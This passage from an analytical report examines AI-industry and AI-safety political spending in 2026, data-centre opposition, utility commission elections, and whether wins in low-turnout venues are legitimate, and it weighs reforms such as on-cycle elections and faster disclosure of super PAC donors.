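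| District 5, November 2026 | 4.16 million | 10.7 points | included above; over $3 million of it for the Republican, Josh Tolbert |

Turnout in 2025 was 21.9% of eligible voters, according to an unofficial count in SaportaReport. Republicans called that year's result an off-year fluke. They were partly right, because Hubbard's margin halved in the rematch, when about 2.6 million more people voted. If everyone who voted in 2025 voted the same way again, the additional voters split about 52% to 48% for Hubbard, a lead of five points compared with 26 in the smaller electorate. Low turnout made the 2025 victory much larger but did not change the winner.

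Even that modest conclusion needs caution, because other things changed between the two elections. Hubbard ran as the incumbent in 2026, and Democrats swept Georgia's statewide offices the same night. A summer Quantus Insights poll showed the rematch almost tied, with a fifth of voters undecided, so the national swing may explain much of the final margin. However, Georgia Power had frozen its basic rates and then lowered bills over the summer, which gave voters less reason to be angry.

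The people who voted in 2025 were also unusual. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *By the numbers* (2025), senior citizens made up almost 40% of them but only about 20% of registered voters. Black and white turnout were both about 20%, whereas white turnout had been 15 points higher than Black turnout in the 2024 presidential election. Atlanta was also electing a mayor that day. Part of Hubbard's 26-point margin therefore came from who was voting in Georgia's cities and had little to do with electricity. Of those who voted, 97% had also voted in 2024. The campaign persuaded some presidential voters to take an interest in an election they might have skipped. It did not bring habitual non-voters into politics, as Berry and Gersen's argument might suggest.

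### The rising price of a quiet commission

Before 2025, companies could support friendly commissioners with little money. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Georgia PSC incumbents take majority of campaign money from regulated utility interests* traces more than 87% of Johnson's contributions since January 2024, and more than 61% of those to the other incumbent, Tim Echols, to donors tied to companies the commission regulates. The institute is a critic of utilities, and donors may simply support people who already agree with them. The sums were small. The Current GA's *Georgia energy workers donate thousands to GOP regulators* (2025) reports that Echols had about $470,000 on hand and Johnson about $185,000 shortly before the 2025 election.

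A year later, pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million on Tolbert alone, but Tolbert lost. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Shelia Edwards in District 5, and other Democrats. In *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*, Krugman (2026) reports that once-overlooked elections for utility regulators in other states also drew millions of dollars in outside spending, and that Democrats won some of them in Republican states.

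The opposition needed relatively little money in 2025. Environmental groups spent more than $3 million in an election with 1.58 million ballots, or about $2 per ballot, while AI groups spent more than $200 per ballot in the Manhattan primary. The environmental groups' figure excludes party spending, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. Their message was probably cheap to spread because people had already seen the issue on their monthly bills.

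The opponents had won only two seats, so the new Democrats were in the minority, and they failed to get the commission to reconsider a grid expansion meant largely for data centres. The 2026 result gave Democrats their first majority in more than 20 years. The industry had kept its advantage for a year after the commission began to attract public attention, because voters could replace only some of the members at a time.

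### Was it the money or AI itself?

AI companies and their investors lost several prominent races in 2026, and their opponents often say that the money backfired. The spending may have turned voters against the candidates it was meant to help, or voters may have disliked AI and data centres regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

The order of events favours the first explanation. Data Center Watch had already counted 142 residents' groups in early 2025, months before Leading the Future existed. Georgians voted out two commissioners that November over electricity bills. Most voters were already wary of AI in an NBC News poll from March 2026, when the AI committees had spent only a fraction of their eventual total. Stanciuc mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, who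 thinks the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

By November the issue was prominent as well as unpopular. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said these subjects had weighed heavily when they chose a candidate for Congress. The Blue Rose survey ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but the questions differ, and a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about grocery prices. The exit poll also covered data centres, which affect household bills, and it followed an autumn of advertisements against technology companies.

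These polls concern AI and data centres, so they reveal little about how people react to a candidate who accepts an AI company's money. Evidence on that comes mainly from campaigners and the industry's own behaviour. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article published by In These Times and written by two organizers from the campaign group Make the Road Action, argues that rejecting technology money helped candidates win several important races. The organizers calculate that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir or its executives lost, including six of the eight who received the most from its executives.

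Losses on that scale are striking because incumbents usually win, but the calculation has no comparison group. To show that the money did harm, the organizers would need to compare these incumbents with similar ones from the same party who took none. Party matters because Democrats won control of Congress that year, and the organizers' examples include two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Darline Graham of South Carolina. Graham's opponent also attacked her over data centres, not only over her backers. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to a progressive after taking positions friendly to the technology industry, is a better example because the national swing cannot explain his loss. But this is a single race, and voters could have been reacting to his positions rather than to donations.

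The industry's behaviour is better evidence. The same article cites press reports that Leading the Future pulled back in the last weeks because it feared its support would hurt candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. People spending their own money have a strong motive to judge its effects correctly, but they could still be wrong, and money that fails to win votes has not necessarily driven any away. The claim that attack advertisements helped Alex Bores by drawing attention to him is also weak, because he had millions of dollars in support too.

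A randomized experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people the same advertisement with and without the name of the company behind it. Until such evidence exists, the most likely explanation is that dislike of data centres and unease about AI came first, and the spending then gave opponents something to campaign against. A large donation is easier to campaign on than a general worry because it has a date, an amount and a named donor.

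Promises to refuse AI money work in a similar way. A candidate can turn down a cheque from a company's executives but not a super PAC's advertisements, so a pledge does little to reduce spending. It mainly shows voters which side the candidate is on, and it is most useful where voters already distrust the donor.

### Where an advantage lasts

The contest model used earlier for campaign spending can include the risk that a rival notices. Suppose a rival will spend B₀ if it does not notice a group's campaign and a larger sum, B₁, if it does. If the chance of notice is p and the group spends A, its chance of winning is

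(1 − p) · A / (A + B₀) + p · A / (A + B₁)

In a hypothetical contest, a rival spends $250,000 if it doesn't notice a group's campaign and $1 million if it does. If the group spends $500,000 and has a 10% risk of being noticed, its chance of winning is 63%. If it spends $2 million and the risk rises to 80%, its chance is 71%. Quadrupling the budget adds eight percentage points, compared with 22 if the rival never noticed either campaign. This example shows why a modest sum can be better value than a large one in a quiet venue.

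This kind of advantage should last longest where the issue is obscure, the other side is unorganized and the spending is hard to see. The details of AI safety law are obscure to most people. When California legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million, the change didn't affect residents' electricity bills or bring construction to their neighbourhoods. A data centre is much harder to overlook. Developers can keep a project quiet for a while, as they did in Harwood with non-disclosure agreements, but only until construction starts.

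Meta's payments to eight members of the Texas House nearly met all three conditions. Each payment was small, few voters follow how the House handles technology bills, and the safety groups that could object have more to do in California and New York. Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Bores met none of the conditions. It was large, it attacked a legislator known for an AI law, and it faced a rival network with money to spend.

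The residents' gains depend on the same conditions, and developers are now the losing side. Rogelberg reports that companies such as OpenAI are trying to rebrand their building plans and are offering benefits to local communities. Some residents will probably accept, particularly if a developer protects them from higher bills. Opponents of data centres are taking the question to larger electorates. Conserve Ohio wants a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and a proposal in Massachusetts for 2028 would require two-thirds of local voters to approve each project. Developers who expect to lose such votes have a better chance in a state legislature. A committee there could limit what towns may ban, and few of the people who voted for the bans would follow the bill.

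## When a win in a low-turnout venue is legitimate

Few of the groups in these contests had to break a law to win. Here, a decision is legitimate if the people who must live with it have good reason to accept it, including those who opposed it or never heard of it. Obeying the law helps, but it may not be enough when a tenth of a district chose the winner or hardly anyone read the amendment.

### Why a quiet win may be unfair

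The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about what is fair and tend to overrate their own interests, so nobody is impartial enough to decide for everyone else. He concludes that a society shows it treats its members as equals by giving each an equal say. Niko Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion in *The Pecking Order* (2023), but he argues that if some people have more opportunity than others to influence the laws, the rest are their social inferiors, even if the laws are good.

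On both accounts, a 3% bloc that casts 16% of the ballots looks like a problem whatever it votes for. But Kolodny's principle concerns opportunity, and someone who could easily have voted and chose not to had the same opportunity as everyone else. The objection therefore depends on how equal the opportunity was. Many states shut unaffiliated voters out of party primaries, and an unusual election date puts off some people more than others. According to UC San Diego, 67% of voters in California's off-cycle city elections were white on average, compared with 57% in city elections held alongside state or national ones.

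Money creates a wider inequality than turnout does. Any registered Democrat in Manhattan's 12th district could vote in the Bores primary, but very few people could spend $8 million on it. Much of the money came from outside the district. City & State (2026) found that donors in Manhattan had supplied only 16% of Bores's campaign donations. His campaign answered that he was raising money "from ordinary Americans wherever he can get it" to fight an industry super PAC. Congress makes law for the whole country, so a donor in San Francisco has a stake in who represents Manhattan, and OpenAI's investors could claim the same stake.

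Another objection is that non-voters must obey the result too. Staying home resembles consent only when people do it because they are content. Others stay home because they think their vote will not matter or because they do not know that an election is happening. Residents of Harwood, North Dakota, heard about a data centre three weeks before construction, and missing a council meeting did not mean they had agreed to it.

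The last objection is that a group may pick a venue because few people will notice, and so avoid having to justify itself to those who would object. This can happen at any level of turnout, as when a member of Congress voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws without knowing that it was in the bill. Motives are hard to prove, but one check is Immanuel Kant's 1795 principle that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could not survive being made public. Safety groups can say openly that they went to Sacramento because California's laws reach nearly all the leading developers, but a company would find it harder to say openly that it chose a race because voters there would not ask who paid for the advertisements.

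### The case for the people who turn up

Primaries and state legislatures are lawful and open. Officials publish election dates months ahead, legislators hold hearings, and anyone can read a bill. Nobody can make the public care about every contest, but somebody still has to decide them. If scrupulous groups avoided venues that get little attention, they would leave them to less scrupulous ones. A duty to campaign only where many people are watching would also favour the rich, since a few neighbours can fill a county meeting but can't pay for advertising in a Senate race.

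People who care more may also deserve more weight. Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), asked what should happen when a minority feels strongly about an issue and the majority barely cares. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 100 nearby households $5,000 and save each of the town's other 900 households $100 in taxes. The losses would total $500,000 and the gains $90,000. If every household voted in its own financial interest, the project would still win 900 to 100. If 60% of the neighbours voted and only 5% of the others did, the project would lose 60 to 45, which is the better result for the town as a whole.

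The same turnout would also block a project that cost each neighbour only $500, even though the others' gains would then exceed the losses. Turnout is a rough measure of how much people care, because it also depends on free time, habit and hearing about the election. Dahl recognized that we can observe what people do but not how strongly they feel, and he doubted that any voting rule could reliably protect minorities with intense preferences.

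The argument from intensity supports the residents most. It supports safety groups less, because most of their supporters do not yet rank AI high among their concerns. It supports large donors least, because the size of a cheque reflects wealth as well as strength of feeling. A $1 million gift from someone with $10 billion is the same share of their wealth as $20 from a household with $200,000.

### Do low-turnout voters know more?

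Defenders of off-cycle elections also say that the few who vote are better informed. Progressive reformers made this argument a century ago when they moved local elections away from national ones, and opponents of a Michigan bill to combine school elections with others made it more recently. If they are right, a small electorate might make better choices for everyone.

Hajnal et al. tested the claim with three surveys. One covered California voters in 500 municipalities, another about 1,400 voters in 30 suburbs, and the third almost 5,000 people in school districts around the country. They compared people who reported voting in on-cycle local elections with people who reported voting in off-cycle ones.

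On-cycle and off-cycle voters did not differ significantly on six of the nine questions in the main comparison, including ones about test scores, charter schools and the mayor's party. On-cycle voters were more likely to know which level of government is responsible for stop signs, and their guesses about school spending per pupil were about $1,100 closer to the truth. Off-cycle voters' guesses about teachers' salaries were about $2,300 closer.

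These surveys compare different people in different places, so they cannot show what happens when a town changes its election date. Hajnal et al. also adjusted for traits such as age and education. This helps test whether similar people know less under one calendar, but the defence is about who turns up. If off-cycle voters knew more because they were older or better educated, the adjustment would hide it. The surveys therefore suggest that a given kind of voter knows about as much on either date, but they leave open whether the smaller electorate as a whole knows a little more.

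Hajnal et al. also used results from 57,000 local contests to follow places that changed their election dates. Holding office raised a candidate's chance of winning by about 50 percentage points in off-cycle elections and about 45 in on-cycle ones. In California, where a 2015 law forced many of the changes, the incumbency advantage fell by 13 points in presidential years. Hajnal et al. take this as a sign that on-cycle voters rely less on a familiar name. It could also mean that national swings remove more local officials, whatever voters know about them.

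School boards provide a more direct test. *Revitalizing Local Democracy* (Hartney 2021) describes research by Julia Payson on California, where voters in presidential years were more likely to re-elect board members whose pupils' test scores had risen. In off-cycle elections, the scores made no difference. Payson suggests that off-cycle voters, many of them teachers, judge boards on a wider set of concerns, such as class sizes and safety. They may be well informed but want different things from other residents. Hartney also co-wrote the newer study, which draws on the same school polls, so the two are not independent evidence.

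None of this research covers party primaries or AI, and it gives the argument from knowledge little support. Even a larger knowledge gap would not settle the matter. Federal law has banned literacy tests since the 1970s, and few people would now defend an election date by saying that it works like a literacy test.

### Whether a public aim excuses the tactic

Safety advocates defend winning safeguards in low-turnout primaries on the grounds that the risks of advanced AI fall on everyone, so the safeguards also protect people who did not vote. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, the non-profit arm of the Public First network, it cited the risks of cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI systems that act outside their users' control (Anthropic, 2026).

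They also argue that the industry will use these venues anyway. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress blames Anthropic instead. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he told Rogelberg, the industry's super PAC might never have existed. The dates partly support each side. Safety groups were sponsoring state bills in 2024, before Leading the Future existed, but Leading the Future was raising election money three months before Public First was founded. Whoever began it, the argument that a rival will use these venues anyway can justify matching the rival's spending, which leaves the result closer to what voters would have chosen without either side, but it cannot justify hiding who paid.

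Critics answer that every side believes it serves the public. Leading the Future's backers may believe in their national framework as sincerely as the safety donors believe in safeguards, so sincerity cannot distinguish a legitimate campaign from an illegitimate one. Critics add that the safety network has a commercial sponsor too. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counts both Anthropic and OpenAI among the donors who have given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups.

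In reply, Anthropic (2026), announcing a second $20 million gift in July, states that neither gift may be used to support or oppose candidates at any level of government. The company calls the gift a way to raise the salience of AI policy, which is the opposite of relying on an inattentive public. Anthropic had also given only $20 million of the more than $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

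The restriction only partly separates the company from the campaigns, because donors who would otherwise have paid for policy work can give to elections instead. Money for policy work can also raise the amount a group may legally spend on elections. Non-profits of this kind may not make politics their primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must stay under half of their spending. If Public First Action spends everything it raises, an extra $20 million for policy work lets it put up to $10 million more of other people's money into elections. The limit probably did not matter by late June, when all the safety groups together had spent nearly $28 million on elections, less than half of the $60 million that Public First Action had raised from others.

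The line between policy work and campaigning is also blurred. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* describes a Public First Action advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging people to call him. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it need not count as political activity. People at Anthropic can still give to campaigns as they please, and Amodei's own $1 million donation to the Public First super PAC did not carry the company's restriction.

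Neither side's aims excuse its methods. Believing that the stakes are enormous is a good reason to campaign hard and to explain the campaign to the people whose lives are at stake.

### Who paid, and when voters can find out

Federal law requires super PACs to name their donors, but the reporting schedule leaves gaps. A committee that spends on a primary normally files a report shortly before the vote, covering money received up to 20 days before it. Dream NYC (2026), a filing by a super PAC that supported Bores, covers money received up to 3 June for a primary on 23 June. The committee had raised about $1.2 million by then, and its sources were public. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that one Anthropic employee had given $290,000 of the first $402,510.

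Donations that arrive after a reporting period closes do not appear until the next regular report, often after the vote. Committees must report large expenditures within a day or two, but those notices seldom name the donors behind them. Most of the money in the Bores race moved during this late period. Transformer's tracker had counted about $5.5 million in support of Bores by early June, and the final total was between $15 million and $19 million. Some of the late spending may have come from donations that were already public. But even a gift made well before the vote could stay hidden. Amodei gave his $1 million in May, and it became public in filings released in mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

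A committee can hide its donors until after a vote by forming, or starting to spend, just before it. Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* counts 65 committees that did this in the 2026 elections, spending about $80 million in at least 26 states before voters could learn who funded them. The clearest example, Lead Left, has nothing to do with AI. It registered on 24 April and spent over $3.1 million supporting left-wing candidates in Democratic primaries in Texas and Pennsylvania. On 20 June, after the votes, it reported that all its money came from a Republican-aligned committee. The timing is legal, as Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* acknowledges.

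Even a prompt disclosure report may list only another organisation as the donor. One committee in the Public First network received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action is a non-profit and does not have to list its own donors. Leading the Future has the same kind of arm, Build American AI, which Citation Needed says obscures where the network's money comes from. Leading the Future's main backers are still well known.

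The formal complaint against Leading the Future concerns the companies it paid, not its donors. Campaign Legal Center filed it with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 5 May, according to the group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to one new company, and American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and give mail centres as their addresses. By late October, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis.

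The watchdog alleges that these companies exist only on paper and argues that the law requires a committee to name the firms that really did the work. It speculates that the firms may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation, or for working for both parties. If the complaint is correct, the network broke the law, but voters lost less than they do when a donor is hidden, because they could still find out that AI investors had paid for the advertisements.

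### Four tests

The objections and defences suggest four questions to ask about a win. The first is whether the group's funders and aims were public before the decision, since a group that hides them avoids having to justify itself. The second is whether opponents had the time and means to respond, because equal opportunity means little without them. The third is whether people outside the venue would support the result, which is the best available substitute for asking non-voters. The fourth is whether people can undo the decision, since losers have more reason to accept one they can reopen.

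A win can pass some of these tests and fail others. The table below applies them to one win for each kind of group, and the reasons for each result follow.

| Test | Safety side: Foushee, North Carolina, March 2026 | Industry side: Pulido, California, June 2026 | Residents: Port Washington, Wisconsin, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open funders and aims | No | Funders yes, aims partly | Yes |
| Chance to answer | Money yes, time no | Weak | Yes |
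| Wider public support | Unclear | Untested | Yes, with a caveat |
| Reversible | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress, faced a primary challenge from Nida Allam, a county commissioner, in a district that includes Durham and Chapel Hill. Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee* reports that Jobs and Democracy, one of Public First's super PACs, spent more than $1.6 million for Foushee, while progressive groups spent nearly $2 million for Allam. Outside spending was therefore fairly even, but WFDD (2026) reports that more than $1 million of the money for Foushee came in the final days, when Allam had little time to respond. Foushee led by 49.18% to 48.22% in the unofficial count reported by Carolina Journal, so the result would have changed if about one voter in 200 had switched from her to Allam.

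The race does badly on openness. Weeks after the vote, Transformer found that Public First's super PACs had disclosed almost nothing about who funded them. The news voters heard was also misleading. In February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had said the company's money would back candidates, and local reports connected the committee with Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had made the restriction on the gift public, and Anthropic revealed it only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thinks the confusion helped Public First look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future. The confusion also let Allam say, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*, that "the AI lobby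 just bought its first seat in Congress."

Polls show wide support for AI safeguards, but they are weak evidence of which of two Democrats voters preferred, and Allam was not really the industry's candidate. The safety side also can't claim that it was only matching Leading the Future, because the outside money for Allam came from progressive groups. Voters can reconsider their choice in two years.

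In California's Assembly District 67, the business donors who backed Mark Pulido were more open than Public First was in North Carolina. Reporters could name Airbnb, Meta, Google and Chris Larsen, and California law makes committees list their largest donors on advertisements. Their aims were less clear, because the donors wanted different things from the legislature, and Wolffe describes an industry trying to get ahead of regulation. The larger problem is that Ada Briceño had little chance to answer. She faced $9.2 million with $500,000 of outside help, and state law limits what each donor can give to a candidate directly. Pulido won again in November, but Briceño was not on that ballot, so the larger electorate never chose between them. Voters can reconsider when his two-year term ends, although a sitting member is usually hard to beat.

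In Port Washington, the ballot question stated what the residents wanted, which was to require voter approval of tax incentives for large projects. The developer opposing them had far more money and the President's support. The vote was off-cycle but not hidden, since it was held on the same day as a state Supreme Court election. Support is strong elsewhere too. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own area.

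That poll also shows the weakest point in the residents' case. People who do not want a data centre nearby may still want one somewhere, and if every town refuses, computer users who had no vote in any of them will be worse off. Port Washington's rule is a mild answer to this problem because it bans nothing and lets voters decide each deal. The city can also repeal it. A developer that leaves may not return, but losing a campus would still be easier to reverse than building one.

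The residents did best on the same tests. The safety lobby failed mainly on openness, and the industry lobby on giving opponents a chance to answer. One case each is not enough to show that this is typical. Leading the Future was open about its main donors in the Bores race and had less money than its opponents there, and Dream NYC disclosed its early donors on time.

### Moving the date

On-cycle elections would deal with the first two objections in local government because many people who now stay home would vote. San Diego's mayoral elections drew about 290,000 voters in February 2014 and 620,000 in November 2020. The change can also save money. Hartney cites an estimate by Concord, California, that a stand-alone election would cost $58,000 and a combined one $25,000. Hajnal et al. list six states that have recently required this change, including New York.

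New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2023, moves most county and town elections outside New York City to even years. Several counties sued, arguing that the state had no right to override their charters, but the state's highest court upheld the law in October 2025. The law matters for data centres because town boards control zoning in much of the state. It doesn't cover cities, villages or offices such as sheriff and district attorney, and the state constitution fixes many of those election dates. In surveys, about two-thirds of Americans prefer combined elections, but in November 2025 New York City's voters rejected a proposal to move their own city elections.

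The reform has drawbacks. Some people who turn out to vote for president will skip the town board race at the bottom of a long ballot. In San Diego in 2012, younger voters did so more than older ones, though Hartney notes that the gain in turnout was far larger. Hartney also concedes that local elections would probably become more partisan. A good supervisor could lose because of a national swing, much as the margin in Georgia's utility race halved when the electorate grew. Local campaigns would have to compete with national ones for voters' attention, which could make it harder for poorly funded residents to be heard.

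Changing election dates would not affect most AI political spending, which has gone into party primaries and state legislative races that already end in November. It also wouldn't make committee work more open. California already requires legislators to publish a bill's final text 72 hours before they vote, yet in 2025 they rewrote SB 53 in the last week of the session, faster than some advocates could respond.

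### Naming donors sooner

Faster disclosure would help primary voters see who funds super PACs before they vote. Candidates must already report donations of $1,000 or more within 48 hours in the last weeks before an election, and Congress could require the same of super PACs. That would remove the advantage super PACs gain by forming shortly before an election. The rule would also have to trace money to its original source, because donors could otherwise stay hidden by giving through a non-profit. According to Citizens Union, New York City requires groups to name their top donors on heavily funded advertisements and mailings, which the organization believes helped weaken big spenders in 2025. The city also matches small donations with public money, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the labels.

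Donors to an unpopular cause may face harassment or lose work if their names are disclosed, and 48-hour reports would burden a small residents' group more than Leading the Future, which has accountants. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure of election spending in 2010, in the same case that freed corporations to spend. But in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. A high disclosure threshold, such as $10,000, would exempt most neighbours and still cover nearly all the money in the Bores race.

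None of this works without enforcement. Kentucky 4th PAC, which spent nearly $6.7 million on a Republican primary in 2026, didn't file its pre-primary report until weeks after the vote, once Campaign Legal Center had complained. The FEC already has a backlog of hundreds of investigations, according to NOTUS, and a fine a year later does not give voters another chance to decide. A committee that expects only a late fine can treat it as a campaign expense.
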